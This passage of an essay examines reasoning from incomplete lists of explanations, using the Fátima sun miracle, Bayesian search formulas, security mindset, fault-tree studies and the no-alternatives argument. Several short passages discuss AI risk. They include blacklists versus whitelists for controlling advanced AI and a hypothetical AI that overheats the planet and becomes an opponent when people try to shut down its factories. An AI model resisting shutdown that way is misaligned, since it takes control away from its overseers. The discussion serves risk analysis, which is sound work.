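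The brightness figures also conflict. Alexander thinks the effect occurs at around 10,000 candelas per square metre, which is also Muse's limit for comfortable staring. Muse puts the midday sun at about a billion. The thickest cloud Alexander has in mind would let through about 5% of that, or 50 million, which is still 5,000 times too bright. Either the effect occurs at much higher brightness than he thinks, or something else dimmed the sun at Fátima.

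Muse also has evidence that an effect in the eye doesn't easily explain, including witnesses who said they saw the colours without looking at the sun, and reports from beaches 120 and 160 kilometres away. Alexander attributes much of this to unreliable memory, and suggests that distant witnesses had heard about the prediction and were looking at the sun too. However, a sceptics' group in Georgia had more than 200 people look at the sun through a solar filter at Conyers, another site of reported miracles. None saw anything unusual, as one would expect if the effect happens in the eye.

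If Alexander is roughly right, the missing explanation was a fairly ordinary combination of afterimages, the right cloud, small eye movements and a crowd with a reason to keep staring. He had thought of afterimages early on but dismissed them as too obvious to account for what so many intelligent people reported. So a list can fail even when the right item is on it, if the person crosses it off after considering only its simplest version.

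### Whether the list was Muse's mistake

One commenter on Bostock's post thought it was perfectly reasonable for Muse to investigate the natural explanations he could think of until a natural cause seemed less likely than a miracle. The commenter thought Muse went wrong by starting with too high a probability for the supernatural and by being more credulous in one direction than the other.

Two people can agree on every step of the elimination and still reach opposite conclusions if they started with very different probabilities. Suppose both think the failure of the natural explanations multiplies the odds of a miracle by 1,000. Someone who started at 1 in 100 should now be about 91% confident, while someone who started at one in a million should be about 0.1% confident.

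Muse thinks it implausible that the three children would have behaved as they did without a real apparition. Evan Harkness-Murphy answers in the sceptical reply *Your Lady of Fatima* that it is far less plausible that an immensely powerful agent exists who can control what people perceive and rearrange the weather.

The commenter also accused Muse of ignoring selection effects. People discuss Fátima because it is among the most persuasive reported miracles, and the most persuasive of many reports would look impressive even if all of them had natural causes. If the best case is weaker than one would expect in a world with miracles, it should even lower one's confidence in God.

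The children's prediction needs the same treatment. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that crowds sometimes gather for promised miracles and mostly go home disappointed, and asked how often this happens. Nobody seems to have counted. Alexander now guesses that the right sort of cloud appears every few days to weeks. If it appears on one day in 20, and 20 crowds gather on separate days to stare at the sun, there is a 64% chance that at least one will see something.

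This is a good account of what went wrong, and it is compatible with Bostock's. Ruling out the known natural causes makes both a miracle and an unknown natural cause more likely, just as it did for the fox-frog and his steamroller. Muse's argument works only if the miracle was more probable than the unknown cause to begin with. Someone who never thinks about the unknown cause won't notice this assumption.

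### Inference to the best explanation

Another commenter denied that the step is a fallacy, because condemning it would mean condemning inference to the best explanation, in which a person compares the explanations that come to mind, judges them by qualities like simplicity and fit with the facts, and accepts the best as probably true. For example, someone who finds their front door unlocked concludes that they forgot to lock it. It would be silly for them to suspend judgment just because there are endless explanations they haven't considered.

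The inference assumes that the truth is among the explanations considered. The commenter thinks this assumption is often reasonable, citing as evidence that people who dispute such an inference usually argue about which explanation is best, and rarely about whether the list is missing one. Bostock might answer that his complaint is precisely that people so rarely question whether the list is complete.

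He can still accept the conclusion about the door, though. People often forget to lock doors, so the explanation is good in itself as well as better than its rivals. The commenter agrees that the method shouldn't be used when all the explanations seem bad. The explanations of Fátima fit that description fairly well in October 2025. Each natural explanation had serious problems, and the miracle was a good explanation only for someone who already thought miracles fairly likely.

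The commenter also objected that Bostock gets things backwards when he asks whether a list covers most of the probability, because people arrive at the probabilities by comparing explanations. Comparing the listed explanations shows how they rank against each other, but not how much probability to leave for unlisted ones. People have to estimate that from something else, such as long experience with doors.

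One of Alexander's readers asked whether it is ever legitimate to infer that a natural explanation exists without being able to give it. Alexander's collection of other sun miracles suggests that it can be. By 2026 he had found at least ten, including one at a Buddhist temple. An effect that appears under different religions is more likely to come from something the crowds share, such as human eyes, and one can infer this without knowing how the effect works.

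### The detective

Another objection was based on a comparison with criminal investigations. A detective follows the likeliest leads until further work isn't worthwhile, and can't treat everyone alive as a suspect. The objector asked what is wrong with an incomplete search if that is good practice.

The answer was that a detective doesn't clear the likely suspects and then conclude that the victim beat himself to death with a lead pipe. Detectives also have a good reference class, and they know that a crime took place. A closer parallel would be a police officer who predicts no murders next year because all the known murderers are in prison and the suspected ones are under watch.

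The objector replied that clearing suspects must eventually make suicide more likely than murder, or no detective could ever conclude that a death was suicide without investigating everyone. That is right, but how many suspects must be cleared depends on how the victim died. If the victim took poison, clearing a few people with a motive might be enough. If the victim was killed with a lead pipe, the detective should keep looking for a murderer even after clearing the whole village.

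## When a failed search is good evidence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Bostock in the comments what a Bayesian should do after a limited search for examples finds none. A Bayesian treats beliefs as probabilities and uses the rules of probability to revise them on new evidence. Shah agreed that a tight logical argument would be better, but said that one usually isn't available. He also applied the question to Bostock's post. He had expected Bostock to find stronger examples of people misled by EFA, so the weak examples in the post made him think the error was less common than he had assumed.

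### The probability after a failed search

Another commenter replied that it depends on the search, and a short calculation shows how. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that there is some way for the event to happen. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find a way if one existed. The search can fail because a way exists and the searcher missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no way, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so

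P(a way exists, given that the search failed) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Someone who starts at 50% and finds nothing in a search with a detection probability of 90% should end at about 9%. If the detection probability is 30%, they should end at about 41%. To get from 50% to 0.5%, they would need a detection probability of about 99.5%, which a brainstorm is unlikely to have.

A low final probability can also come from a low starting one. Someone who starts at 1% and does the poor search, with d at 30%, ends at 0.7%. That may be a good estimate, but the search barely changed it, so they have to defend the 1%.

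Searching for longer only helps if it keeps raising d. Suppose half the possible ways are ones that nobody on a team would ever think of. Then d can't go above 50% however long the team works, and a team that starts at 50% can't get below 33%.

A rough check on d is to have two people make lists separately. If one lists 20 items, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both, then the first person found 10 of the second person's 15, or two-thirds. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so this estimate is likely to be too high.

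One commenter defended EFA with the example of looking for lost keys before leaving the house. Each empty place makes it less likely that the keys are in the house, and more likely that the commenter's wife went out with both sets. Suppose the commenter starts with a 30% chance that the keys are in the coat pockets, 25% on the hall table, 15% in the kitchen, 10% somewhere in the house that won't come to mind, and 20% with the wife. The probability that the keys are in the house starts at 80%, then falls to 71%, 56% and 33% as the commenter checks the three places and finds nothing. It doesn't reach zero, because the keys could still be somewhere in the house that the commenter hasn't thought of.

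The commenter also listed ways this reasoning can fail, such as checking too few places or forgetting the pockets. If the pockets go unchecked, there is still a 67% chance that the keys are in the house. The reasoning also fails if the keys are very unlikely to be anywhere else. If the commenter came in with the keys an hour ago and nobody has left since, the chance that they are elsewhere might be 0.1%. With the same 10% chance that they are in a forgotten place, the keys are still 99% likely to be in the house after all three checks fail, so the commenter has most likely forgotten a place.

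### Security mindset

Bostock's three-sentence computer security example relies on a distinction from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks, including clever ones, and blocks each of them. Someone with security mindset also asks which assumptions the system's safety depends on, and tries to do without them. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* says that ordinary paranoia rests on an EFA and that security mindset mostly consists of getting past it.

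The main example in the dialogue is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else on the disk. They could then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven. But an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven, so the extra keys add much less protection than one would expect from their number.

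The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares it with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have a password to type in. This works however the attacker got the file, including by methods the programmer never imagined.

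In another example, companies sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages with bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what might arrive at the address, but it wouldn't have needed to if it had refused to depend on an address it didn't control.

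Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. A blacklist forbids the methods that its designers consider dangerous, so it allows any method they forgot. A whitelist is also incomplete, but it forbids whatever was left out, because it allows only methods that an operator has approved. Where a whitelist is available, it is probably the most useful answer to Bostock's problem, though it can still include something harmful.

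Even with security mindset, a programmer still needs a complete list. The security expert in the dialogue suggests writing down the argument that a system is safe and then asking whether it includes all the factual assumptions, but that list could have gaps too. She also wants the password file protected in case the hash can be broken. This approach gives the programmer a shorter argument, with fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. The expert admits that people who think this way still sometimes build insecure systems.

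### When someone is looking for the gap

David Manheim argues that EFA fails in adversarial settings, where an opponent looks for whatever the list has missed. Suppose a machine has ten equally likely causes of accidental failure, and an engineer fixes nine. The risk falls by 90%, so it matters little that the engineer never thought of the tenth. But if a building has ten ways in and nine are shut, a burglar who knows about the tenth can get in as easily as before.

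Testing also works much better against accidents than against attackers. A lift that failed on one trip in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of making 3,000 trips without a fault. A fault-free record that long is therefore good evidence that failures are rare, whatever their causes, as long as future trips resemble past ones. MIRI's dialogue describes a program that takes a kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one.

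Real opponents are usually in between, because they have to search too. If the burglar knows only three of the ten ways in, picked at random, there is a 30% chance that the open one is among them. Blocking the obvious routes therefore helps, and how much it helps depends on whether the opponent searches better than the defender.

Manheim counts an AI that is trying to kill people as an adversarial case. Bostock's example of an overheated planet is a less obvious one, since the AI's choice of heat isn't a response to people blocking its other weapons. But the AI would become an opponent once people tried to shut down its factories.

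In a reply in the comments, someone who appears to be Bostock goes further and treats nearly all arguments as adversarial unless there is strong outside evidence that they aren't. The commenter reasons that, just as an attacker picks the route a defender missed, the arguments that reach people are the ones that have already proved persuasive. The commenter makes an exception for a colleague at a trading firm who openly discusses strategies and regularly makes money with them.

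To test this, suppose that half of all conclusions are false. An honest investigator notices the flaw in 90% of the false ones and drops them, but builds a convincing list for the rest. An advocate builds a convincing list for 80% of the false ones. Both can build one for every true conclusion. When a reader sees a convincing list, the conclusion is 9% likely to be false if the list came from the investigator, and 44% if it came from the advocate. If the reader can't tell them apart and one source in five is an advocate, the probability is 19%.

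So it takes only a few advocates to double the reader's doubt. But a reader who assumes everyone is an advocate will stay at 44% even after hearing from the investigator, and will waste most of what the investigator found. That assumption also applies to Bostock's post, which is persuasive and has a catchy name for other people's mistakes. It seems better to ask what a particular source would have done if the search had had the opposite result.

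### How people judge what a list leaves out

The formula needs a value for d, and people tend to overestimate how much a list covers. The best-known evidence is a 1978 experiment about cars that won't start, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

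Two other groups of students saw trees with three branches missing, and their instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share into "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
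|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share into "other" with one pruned tree and 28% with the other, which left out familiar causes such as flat batteries and empty fuel tanks. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41%. But there were only 29 mechanics, so the comparison is rough. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

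Doctors make a similar mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the longer list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The first group gave other diagnoses a substantial probability, but it was still too low.

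The way a list describes the possibilities can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case of fever and headache, and listed either sinusitis alone or sinusitis and four others as possible causes. 20% of the students given only sinusitis would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those given the longer list.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. The obvious explanation is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two other explanations, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to and that they trust the tree to be complete. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and that unclear categories could add to it.

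Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that these explanations are incomplete. In their account, people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see and then don't adjust enough. An equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so the probability assigned to "Other" could rise on a pruned tree even if nobody had thought about the missing branches. The effect was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

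*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that knowledge reduced the error on pruned fault trees without removing it. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) repeated an earlier study on the effect of categories, though not the car experiment itself. It tested 603 Americans and mostly found the same effect, but weaker. Of its eleven estimates, seven were in the original direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. So the direction of the error is fairly well established, but its size in the 1978 study may not carry over to other lists.

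### The no alternatives argument

Scientists also draw conclusions from failed searches. Physicists sometimes defend string theory, which may never have direct experimental evidence, partly on the grounds that nobody has found a good rival. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when this kind of reasoning supports a theory. They show only that failing to find rivals can raise a theory's probability. This is a weaker claim than Sherlock Holmes's rule, which they quote at the start of *Inferring the unconfirmed* (2014), that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true.

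The proof concerns the unknown number of rival theories that would also meet the scientists' requirements. It assumes that as this number rises, neither the chance that the theory is right nor the chance that scientists find no rivals goes up, and that in at least some cases both fall. Scientists must also be unsure how many rivals there are. For any given number of rivals, the failure to find one must be independent of whether the theory is right. The number of rivals must also be independent of how hard the problem is.

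Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or ten. With no rivals it has an 80% chance of being right, and with ten it has a 10% chance, so before any search its overall chance is 45%. If the ten exist, scientists have a 40% chance of missing them all. If they search and find none, the probability that the theory has no rivals rises to 71%, and the probability that it is right rises to 60%.

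The result depends heavily on that 40%. If the problem is so hard that scientists would miss all ten rivals 95% of the time, the theory rises only from 45% to 46%. The theorem still holds, but the increase is too small to matter much. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies to this sort of worry that a worthwhile increase needs only assumptions that are plausible in a successful field of research. A field's track record therefore matters, because if its theories have often passed later tests, that is some evidence that its scientists don't usually miss the right one.

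The assumption that difficulty and the number of rivals are independent is also doubtful, since a hard problem might have more possible answers. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without this assumption. Empiricists, who want support for a theory to come from observation, object that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept another kind of support. In the example above, the equal chances of no rivals and ten were made up, so a critic can accept the calculation and still ask what observation justifies them.

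### Suggestions from the comments

One commenter wondered whether the mistake is just forgetting to include "other" in the list and give it a probability. Including it stops people from treating the listed possibilities as if they must add up to 100%. But everyone in the fault-tree experiments had an "other" category, and they still gave it too little probability. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest breaking broad categories into more specific ones, which would have reminded the doctors of appendicitis. That doesn't help with diseases they have never heard of, and for those it is more useful to count how often the true answer was missing from old lists of the same kind.

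Another suggestion was to keep a model's output separate from one's overall estimate. A forecaster's model might give a risk of 0.1% based on the routes they have considered. If they are 90% confident that the model is roughly right, and would put the risk at 5% if it were wrong, their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

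This shows where the disagreement is, but the 5% isn't based on a model. The commenter accepted that the last step is hard to explain, and warned that a final estimate close to the model's doesn't prove that someone forgot the remainder. They may have considered it and judged it small, as some of the XPT's superforecasters may have done. The commenter suggested looking for related questions that people understand better. Someone else suggested replacing "What's your p(doom)?" with narrower questions, such as whether doom includes a permanent dystopia and whether the period is this century or forever. Narrower questions make it easier to see what a list has to cover, though they don't complete the list.

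The commenter who told Shah that it depends on the search proposed testing calibration, which is whether events happen as often as a person's probabilities imply. If an expert can make 200 statements in a field, give each a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and be wrong about once, they have probably been searching well enough. Few people are that well calibrated without practice. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time, and those given at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time.

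Even 200 statements are a fairly weak test. Someone who thinks their error rate is 0.5% when it is really 1% has a 40% chance of making no more than one mistake in 200 statements. Forecasters of human extinction can't collect anywhere near 200 comparable results.

The commenter recommended treating any estimate of 0.5% or lower on a new, confusing or adversarial subject as ridiculous unless it follows from a theorem or a law of physics. That goes too far, because if a question has 1,000 possible answers and only one can be right, at least 801 of them must have a probability of 0.5% or less. The warning makes more sense for a broad claim such as "no AI will ever cause human extinction", because being 99.5% sure of it means being sure about many routes to extinction at once.
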